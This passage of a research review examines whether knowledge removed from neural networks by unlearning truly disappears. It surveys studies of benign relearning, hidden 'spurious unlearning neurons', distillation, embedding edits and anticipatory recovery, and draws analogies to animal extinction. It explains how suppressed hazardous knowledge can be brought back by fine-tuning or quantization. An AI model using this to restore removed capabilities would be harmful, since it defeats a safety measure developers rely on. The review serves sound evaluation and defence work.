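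The largest return of unlearned knowledge that Lin and colleagues report is misleading. With a method called LIP, accuracy on the first class rose from zero to 74 percent, but accuracy on the retained classes had fallen to 0.01 percent. A broken model that gave the same answer to almost every picture would produce this pattern.

Results in language models are mixed. In *Forgetting-MarI* (2025), models tended to relearn earlier material over three successive removals with one older method, but not with the paper's method. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), a new method removed four topics in turn, beginning with the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials. After the fourth removal, the models still answered none of the questions about the first three. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) removed 400 examples in five rounds, and its model stayed close to the retrained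 model throughout.

Repeated unlearning can also force a trade-off between forgetting the targeted knowledge and keeping the rest. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested four successive unlearning requests on news articles. One method had a higher forgetting score after the fourth request than after the first, but it lost 37 percent of its score on retained knowledge. An addition to the method cut that loss to 3 percent, but the forgetting score fell by 28 percent. Removed knowledge therefore does not always return, although the most encouraging results come from new methods tested by their own developers.

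### How far this resembles resurgence

In resurgence, a rat returns to an old lever when the lever that replaced it stops giving rewards. Continual unlearning looks similar because the old behaviour returns without retraining, but most unlearning methods don't teach a replacement behaviour that a later unlearning request could remove.

SalUn comes closest because it trains the model to give other labels to pictures of a removed class, and a later request may remove one of those labels. But each request removed only three of nearly 100 remaining classes, so it would have affected about 3 percent of the substitute labels, far too few to account for a return of 16 or 38 percent. NegGrad had the largest return even though it teaches no substitute label.

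Researchers could test for resurgence by training a classifier to label every picture of a removed class as one other class, the substitute. They would then remove the substitute from one copy of the model and an unrelated class from another. If the original label returned more often in the first copy, losing the substitute would be the likely cause.

### Return after harmless fine-tuning

Removed knowledge can also return when developers fine-tune a model on harmless text that doesn't contain it, which researchers call benign relearning. BLUR tests this with text at three levels of relevance. For models that had unlearned Harry Potter, the most relevant text described the character, the next was about wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant was meaningless Latin-like filler. None of these texts answered the test questions. Hu and colleagues measured how much of the original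 model's answer reappeared in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1.

After one method of unlearning, the Harry Potter score was 0.29. Training on the most relevant text raised it to 0.49, and training on the text about magic raised it to 0.35, but training on the filler left it at 0.29. Hu and colleagues concluded that more relevant text generally brings back more of the unlearned knowledge. Their results for famous people fit this conclusion less well. After another method of unlearning, training on text about car brands raised the score from 0.11 to 0.26, slightly more than training on text about films and celebrities did.

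BLUR also includes questions that combine a forgotten subject with an unrelated one. Models that had unlearned Harry Potter reproduced about half as much of their usual answer to a question about another book when a Harry Potter question came first. A model retrained without Harry Potter should not have this difficulty, so the unlearning may have taught a reaction to the subject as well as removing facts. This evidence is weak because Hu and colleagues give no matching figure for the original model, whose answers may also have changed when it was given two questions at once.

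Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, dispute how much the text's topic matters. They point out that BLUR's sets of text differ in size, so a model that reads each set once gets more training from the larger ones. When they gave every set the same number of training steps and compared the highest scores reached during training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even the filler then brought back about as much unlearned knowledge as the other texts. However, taking the highest of several fluctuating scores raises the result for every set and could hide small differences between them.

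Their main experiment used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A language model that had learned all of them then unlearned ten authors. The test asked for the authors' full names, and the researchers compared two kinds of further training:

- The topical set asked other questions about the ten forgotten authors, such as where they were born.
- The similarly worded set asked for the full names of different authors.

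To measure similarity of wording, Yoon and colleagues counted the fewest single-character changes that turn one sentence into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer sentence)

The similarly worded set scored 0.45 against the test questions, and the topical set 0.23. With all three unlearning methods, the similarly worded set brought back more names. After 50 steps of one method, the similarly worded set restored names within a few updates, while the topical set restored none, even though it contained the forgotten names. A model that had never learned these invented names could hardly have produced them after training on other authors, so the names must have survived unlearning.

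Yoon and colleagues explain this by dividing each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name that follows. They compared how badly the unlearned model predicted the two parts:

loss ratio = average error on the template ÷ average error on the name

The ratio rose during unlearning. The questions and answers all followed the same pattern, so the training had mostly suppressed that pattern. Similar sentences about other authors restored the pattern, and the name came back with it.

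If this is right, varied wording should force the unlearning to act on the names. When the researchers paraphrased the questions before unlearning, the loss ratio approached 1. After 50 steps of unlearning, the similarly worded set no longer brought the names back. The model also retained more information about the other authors, with an average score of 0.31 instead of 0.16. This is good evidence that repetitive wording caused the return in TOFU. It is less clear that wording explains the BLUR results, where the similarity scores for Harry Potter ranged only from 0.18 to 0.19.

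Huang and colleagues suggest how their equation for fine-tuning could explain benign relearning. Training on related text may change the model's predictions more for answers that contain the removed knowledge than for answers that don't. The driving force would then push the model towards the old answers, even though none of them appears in the training data. They apply this explanation only to knowledge gained through fine-tuning, because their equation doesn't cover pretraining.

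Developers who control a model can partly restore unlearning that later training has undone. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the unlearning methods it tested withstood further fine-tuning, but applying the same unlearning change again restored part of the effect. This takes little enough compute to repeat after each round of fine-tuning, but it can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

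### Neurons that hide knowledge

Removed knowledge may return without further training. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this can happen when developers compress an unlearned model by storing its weights less precisely. A likely reason is that unlearning changes many weights so slightly that rounding reverses the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49, both values round to 0.5 at one decimal place.

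Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for hidden knowledge inside two models with 3 billion parameters that had unlearned facts about celebrities. They estimated each neuron's influence on the probability of the old answer:

influence = the neuron's activity × the change in the answer's probability per unit of activity

Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the score of the right answer. Unlearning could erase this knowledge by reducing that contribution to 0, or hide it by leaving the 3 in place and making another neuron contribute −3. The model gives the same output either way, but if the knowledge is only hidden and later training weakens the second neuron's contribution to −1, the answer's score rises to 2. Similarly, the box in which a rat undergoes extinction may act as a safety signal that cancels the fear that a tone would otherwise still cause.

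In most of the unlearned models, negative influences had grown more than positive ones had shrunk. Yang and colleagues call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons". They also tested whether the models' middle layers favoured the right answer or a random wrong one. Layers with no knowledge of the answer should favour each about half the time. After one common unlearning method, some layers favoured the right answer only about 20 percent of the time. The model must still have had information about which answer was right for the result to fall so far below chance.

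The evidence that unlearned knowledge returns during later training is uneven. The researchers tested models on three-option questions, keeping only those the models got wrong. After training on 1,000 ordinary instructions, Llama models answered 14 to 33 percent of these questions correctly, depending on the unlearning method. A model that began to guess would score about 33 percent, so these increases may not be returning knowledge. One result for the other model, Qwen, was 64 percent, well above chance.

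After Llama was trained on a tenth of the forgotten facts, its accuracy on the rest reached 68 percent with one unlearning method and 48 percent with another. Yang and colleagues then added a penalty for increasing negative influences during unlearning, which pushed the training to reduce positive influences instead. With the penalty, accuracy reached only 15 percent. After training on ordinary instructions, however, the penalised model scored 13 percent, only slightly lower than the 14 percent for the best of the other Llama models.

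Influence scores estimate what each neuron contributes, but they don't prove that a particular neuron suppresses knowledge. A stronger test is to delete the suspected neurons and see whether the knowledge returns. Jain and colleagues restored an old ability in their small counting networks by deleting a few neurons.

### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

If unlearning leaves knowledge in the weights, developers could keep the model's new behaviour but discard its weights. Distillation does this by training a second network, the student, to imitate the outputs of the first, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation to test whether a model can retain knowledge while behaving exactly as if it had never learned it.

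Researchers trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. The English-only model then served as the teacher for two students, one that started as a copy of the bilingual model and one that started from random weights. Both learned to match the teacher almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English. The researchers then trained the teacher and both students on Korean for 500 steps. The student copied from the bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the teacher, while the student that started from random weights learned it at about the teacher's speed. An arithmetic experiment, in which models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division, gave the same result.

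This is some of the clearest evidence that behaviour alone can't show what a model has lost. The students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference must have come from their starting weights. The result also means better unlearning targets would not be enough, because the English-only model is exactly what unlearning is meant to imitate.

Developers don't normally have such a teacher, so Lee and colleagues next used ordinary unlearned models to teach students with random weights. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen the data. The result depended on how well the teacher had unlearned. The weakest arithmetic teacher kept only 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8 percent of the forgotten problems right. A better teacher kept 80 percent accuracy and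 got only 1.3 percent of the forgotten problems right, and its student was more resistant to relearning.

Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the unlearned model only partly and then repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The setting α controls how much of the old network remains, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.3 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.218. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one until it recovers at least 95 percent of its performance on the material to keep, or has gone through the training data once.

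More damage gave more resistance but took longer to repair. An α of 0.2 already helped with Korean, while arithmetic needed about 0.55 or more. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It also required people to label only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering would require them to label all of it.

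These students come close to passing this report's test for erasure, since they relearned about as slowly as a model that had never had the ability. But a student that started from fully random weights was a new network. It copied the old network's behaviour without acquiring the hidden ability, and the old network itself was unchanged. Wolf and colleagues similarly avoided a policy's faults by restarting from an earlier model. The partly damaged networks are better evidence that developers can remove an ability from weights that once contained it.

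The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model with about 2 billion parameters. The model became more resistant to relearning hazardous knowledge, but its score on a broad test of general knowledge was 4.88 percent lower. Some other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, because they used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining. Companies that already distil large models into cheaper ones could apply unlearning before distillation at little extra cost.

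### Editing the embeddings

Methods that take less compute have reduced relearning without stopping it. The method in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also targets minor components of a model's internal representations. This made models more resistant to relearning, but some knowledge still came back. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) propose that earlier methods missed knowledge stored in the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model first converts tokens. Each embedding already carries some of its token's meaning, but most unlearning methods change later layers and leave embeddings, such as the one for "Hogwarts", unchanged.

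Their method, EMBER, breaks each embedding into a sum of features that small groups of tokens share. It identifies the features that belong mainly to the unwanted concept and subtracts them:

new embedding = old embedding − δ × (sum of the concept's features in that token)

where δ sets the strength of the edit. The rest of the embedding stays the same. After the researchers removed Harry Potter from one model, it could still answer a question about Prince Harry.

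Suslik and colleagues tested EMBER on 18 concepts, with multiple-choice questions for which guessing would give 25 percent. After unlearning, they trained each model on a few paragraphs about the concept. Llama-3.1-8B then scored 70 percent with one earlier unlearning method and 76 percent with another, compared with 84 percent before any unlearning. Adding EMBER lowered these scores to 47 and 52 percent. When they combined EMBER with their own method for editing the later layers, the model scored 35 percent, about 6 points higher than before it was trained on the paragraphs.

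EMBER's effect depended on which features it edited as well as which tokens. EMBER alone lowered Llama's accuracy on the unwanted concepts to 46 percent before any relearning. Adding random noise to the same embeddings left accuracy at 77 percent, and replacing them with an average embedding left it at 70 percent. EMBER changed at most 174 of Llama's tokens for any concept, but the model sometimes wrote incoherently about tokens closely tied to the concept. EMBER also edited only English tokens, so the same knowledge might remain accessible in another language.

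The remaining 6 points may not come from surviving knowledge, because the relearning paragraphs were about the concept and could have taught the model something new. To find out, researchers would need to use the same paragraphs to train a model that had never learned about the concept.

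## Forgotten material that is recovered or relearned faster

Networks often forget by accident during ordinary training, not only through deliberate unlearning. In continual learning, a network trains on one set of material after another instead of on everything together, and its performance on the earlier material can drop sharply. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe (2025) describe four kinds of remedy in *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments*: limiting how far the parameters can move, freezing or separating parts of the network, mixing old examples into the new training, and resetting units that contribute little. Accidental forgetting is a useful test of whether a network that performs worse has actually lost what it learned, because it hasn't been trained to hide the old material.

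### Recovery in a repeating sequence

Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, fine-tuned a language model with 1 billion parameters on 100 news articles. They trained it on one article at a time, for ten steps each, and went through the list five times in the same order. Throughout training, they tracked how badly the model predicted the first article.

During the second pass, the error on the first article rose while the model trained on the others, as catastrophic forgetting would predict. But it peaked at around the sixtieth article and then fell. Before the first article came round again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. The other articles followed the same pattern, which Yang and colleagues call anticipatory recovery and measure as

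recovery = (peak error − error just before the article returns) ÷ (peak error − error just after the model last trained on it)

If the error is 1 just after training, peaks at 3 and falls to 2 before the article returns, the recovery is 0.5.

In a comparison run, the first article still opened every pass, but the researchers shuffled the other 99. The error on the first article kept rising until that article returned. Both runs had the same number of training steps between appearances of the article, so neither the delay nor the amount of training can explain the recovery in the other run. Spontaneous recovery in animals needs only a delay, but this recovery needed training on the articles that usually came shortly before the forgotten one, so those articles were more like a reminder.

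The effect was much stronger in a model with 410 million parameters than in one with 160 million, and even stronger in larger models, up to 2.8 billion. A weaker effect also appeared in models that started from random weights, if they had enough layers and each layer was wide enough.

The model never saw two articles together, so it could not have read their order from the text. Training on an article also helped the one before it nearly as much as the one after it. This suggests that the model had come to represent neighbouring articles similarly, rather than learning which came next. Yang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy model. A slow part gives each article a position, p, and a fast part, w, jumps to whatever suits the current article. In the simplest version, a training step on article i is

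p_i ← p_i + α(w − p_i), followed by w ← p_i

where α is the learning rate. The error on an article grows with the distance between its position and w. Suppose w is at 0 after training on article 1, article 2 is at 10, and α is 0.1. Training on article 2 moves its position to 9, and w jumps there too. If the order never changes, each article moves towards the same neighbour on every pass, and the positions gradually form a ring. Training on the last few articles then brings w close to the first one before it returns. With shuffling, each article has a different neighbour every time, so no such ring forms.

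The real model's last-layer weights traced a spiral that made one full turn per pass, as expected if this explanation is right. However, the toy model doesn't explain why recovery is stronger in language models than in other networks.

A follow-up, *Is your LLM a Sequence Model on the Training History?* (2026), found anticipation during pretraining when examples of each class arrived in predictable bursts. It occurred even when the next class depended on the previous two, which simple similarity between neighbours does not seem enough to explain.

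Developers usually shuffle their training data, which would prevent this kind of recovery. If they instead updated a model in a fixed cycle of stages, a behaviour removed at one stage might start to return before the model repeated the stage that had taught it. This is only a possibility, because the experiments measured how well models predicted their training material and did not test for misbehaviour.

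### Recovery while learning something else

A model can also recover forgotten material when its training order doesn't repeat. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on two groups of invented biographies, A and B. For each question, such as a person's home town, they assigned half of the possible answers to group A and the other half to group B. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

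The model's recall of group A collapsed before it had learned the new facts. Recall partly returned as the model learned them, even though it never saw group A's biographies again, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly without collapsing.

Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to what the facts have in common. All the questions about home towns have similar wording, so training on new ones shifts the model's internal representations of the old ones in the same direction, towards group B's half of the answers. The model also rescales each representation to a fixed size. A large shared shift therefore shrinks the part that is specific to each fact:

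specific part after rescaling = d ÷ √(d² + s²)

where d is the size of the specific part before rescaling and s is the size of the shift. If d is 1, a shift of 3 reduces the specific part to 0.32. Reducing the shift to 0.5 brings it back to 0.89.

At first the shift helps the model with the new facts, because the parts specific to each one still point to wrong answers. Once those parts point to the right answers, the shift interferes, and further training partly reverses it, which makes the old facts accessible again. Meanwhile, smaller changes to individual facts build up and cause the final decline.

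Two tests support this account. Subtracting the average change in the model's outputs for group A removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Varying the learning rate and batch size changed the number of steps before the lowest point by a factor of three, but hardly changed the model's accuracy on the new facts at that point. The recovery therefore depended on progress with the new facts rather than on the amount of training.

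The researchers also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts and tracked real facts it already knew. The known facts became inaccessible and then partly recovered when the new facts were random details about invented people, but they did not recover when the new facts were the manufacturers of real products. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product gives a hint about the manufacturer, so the shared shift remains useful and training never reverses it. However, the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

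Even in the product experiment, removing the largest single direction of change from each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, so those facts had survived. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. A developer who tests a model partway through fine-tuning could therefore mistake a temporary loss of access for lasting removal. These experiments covered only facts, so it is unknown whether unwanted behaviours can return in the same way.

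### How researchers measure savings

Hermann Ebbinghaus, a nineteenth-century psychologist, first described savings, the faster relearning of something that seemed forgotten. A simple measure is

savings = 1 − (effort to relearn ÷ effort to learn for the first time)

If a list of words took 20 readings to learn and later takes 15 to relearn, the savings in effort are 25 percent. For a neural network, effort can mean the number of training updates. But practice with similar facts may also speed up relearning, so researchers need a comparison network.

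Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, separated memory of a particular fact from this general readiness to learn. The experiment used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and invented facts, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium. Copies of the model had one of three histories with each fact:

- In the learned history, the training text stated the fact.
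- In the control history, the text mentioned Myrorak and zoridium, but never together.
- In the wrong-answer history, the text gave Myrorak's element as queltrium.

All the copies then trained on other new facts, with no review of the old ones. After 100 steps, when forgetting was close to its deepest, Zhou taught each copy the correct fact and measured its progress in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

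where p is the correct answer's share of the probability among eight possible answers. Zhou averaged the gain over several points in the first 16 updates. Copies that had once learned the fact gained 0.177 more than the controls, which means that their odds of answering correctly grew by about 19 percent more. The advantage appeared in all three training runs.

Copies with the wrong-answer history learned no faster than the controls, with an average difference of −0.002, so practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element doesn't seem to explain the faster relearning. This comparison is imperfect, because the wrong answer may have interfered with learning the right one and offset some benefit from practice.

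Earlier learning saved only about 0.7 of an update compared with the controls. Completely new facts took about four updates to reach a probability of 90 percent, so the saving was roughly 18 percent of the updates needed to learn a new fact. This percentage is less certain than the log-odds result because it relies on a separate set of facts.

Forgetting was also incomplete, as copies that had learned a fact still favoured the right answer more than the controls did when relearning began. The savings remained after Zhou adjusted for this difference. A harsher method removed the difference almost completely, but only by ruining the model. From step 50 to step 250, the savings stayed between about 0.18 and 0.21 while the difference in behaviour shrank and then grew again, so the model's current answers were a poor guide to how much earlier learning would help.

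Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, found faster relearning after what looked like more complete forgetting. They trained speech-recognition models on one language and then only on another, to imitate children adopted abroad who lose their first language. After a model switched from German to French, its accuracy on German fell to 25.9 percent, about the same as with scrambled input (25.4 percent). They measured this by attaching the original German output stage to the changed model, so a mismatch between the two may explain some of the drop.

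The models relearned their first language 14 percent faster than models that had never been trained on it. They also relearned it faster than models that had started with a related language, so familiarity with similar sounds can't explain the whole advantage. Much or all of the advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had not switched languages. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that early layers resist change because all later layers depend on their output.

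### Extinction within a prompt

Language models can also learn temporarily from the text in a prompt, without any change to their weights. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, tested whether a response learned this way can be extinguished and then return. In linear attention, one way of moving information between tokens, the model keeps a table of associations, S, and updates it with each new item. If k stands for a cue and v for its outcome, three common rules are

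accumulating: S ← S + kᵀv

decaying: S ← γS + kᵀv

error-correcting: S ← S + βkᵀ(v − kS)

where γ is a number below 1 and β is a learning rate. The error-correcting rule is the Rescorla-Wagner model of animal conditioning, with kS as the animal's prediction.

In an extinction trial, v is 0, so the accumulating rule leaves the association unchanged and the decaying rule weakens all associations equally. Only the error-correcting rule specifically weakens the association with the extinguished cue.

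The table shows how much of a learned response disappeared in direct simulations of each rule and in small, trained one-layer networks. Softmax is the standard form of attention in language models and has no exact equivalent in conditioning theory.

| Attention rule | Response removed, simulation | Response removed, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulating | 0% | 0% |
| Decaying | 18% | 1% |
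| Error-correcting | 97% | 96% |
| Error-correcting, with a separate learning rate for each cue | 100% | 76% |
| Softmax | 50% | 99% |

Qiao then presented other cues for a while before testing the extinguished one again. With a single table of associations, the three rules above can't produce spontaneous recovery if the later cues don't overlap with the extinguished one. The response either stays the same or decays. Networks with several layers might behave differently, so Qiao tested them too.

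Two-layer networks with the error-correcting rule at first seemed to recover 8.11 percent of the original response. But the networks tended to respond to any cue, including new ones, with the outcome from the prompt. Some tests also came later in the prompt than any position used in training. After Qiao added a comparison with a new cue and kept the tests within the trained range, the largest average rise across 60 networks in 20 settings was only 0.29 percent.

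The error-correcting rule also showed no savings in simulation. After extinction, one new pairing produced only 1.06 times the response it produced for a fresh cue. The Rescorla-Wagner model predicts this when it leaves out the surroundings, so the experiment doesn't rule out renewal. The results come from networks with at most two layers and apply only to learning within a prompt, so they don't conflict with the savings that Zhou and Plantinga and colleagues found in trained weights.

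### Animals and networks after a rule change

Durstewitz and colleagues list several ways animals respond differently from neural networks when the rules of a task change. Animals often need only a few trials to learn a new rule, and they build on rules and skills they already have. Their performance and prefrontal cortex activity tend to change suddenly rather than gradually. They also keep trying other options when the rules are stable. Durstewitz and colleagues include extinction as well, because they regard it as suppression rather than unlearning.

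Some of these contrasts are weaker than they seem. Zhou's model learned a new fact in about four updates, although a fact is simpler than a rule. Durstewitz and colleagues acknowledge that some networks also show sudden jumps during training. Suppression without unlearning also occurs in language models, since most of the facts that OLMo 2 stopped recalling were still in its weights.

Animals and models differ more clearly in the timing of learning. Connections in the brain change over anything from less than a second to days or longer, and animals never stop learning, whereas developers usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it. Continued exploration may also matter, since a policy that assigns nearly all its probability to one action rarely tries another.
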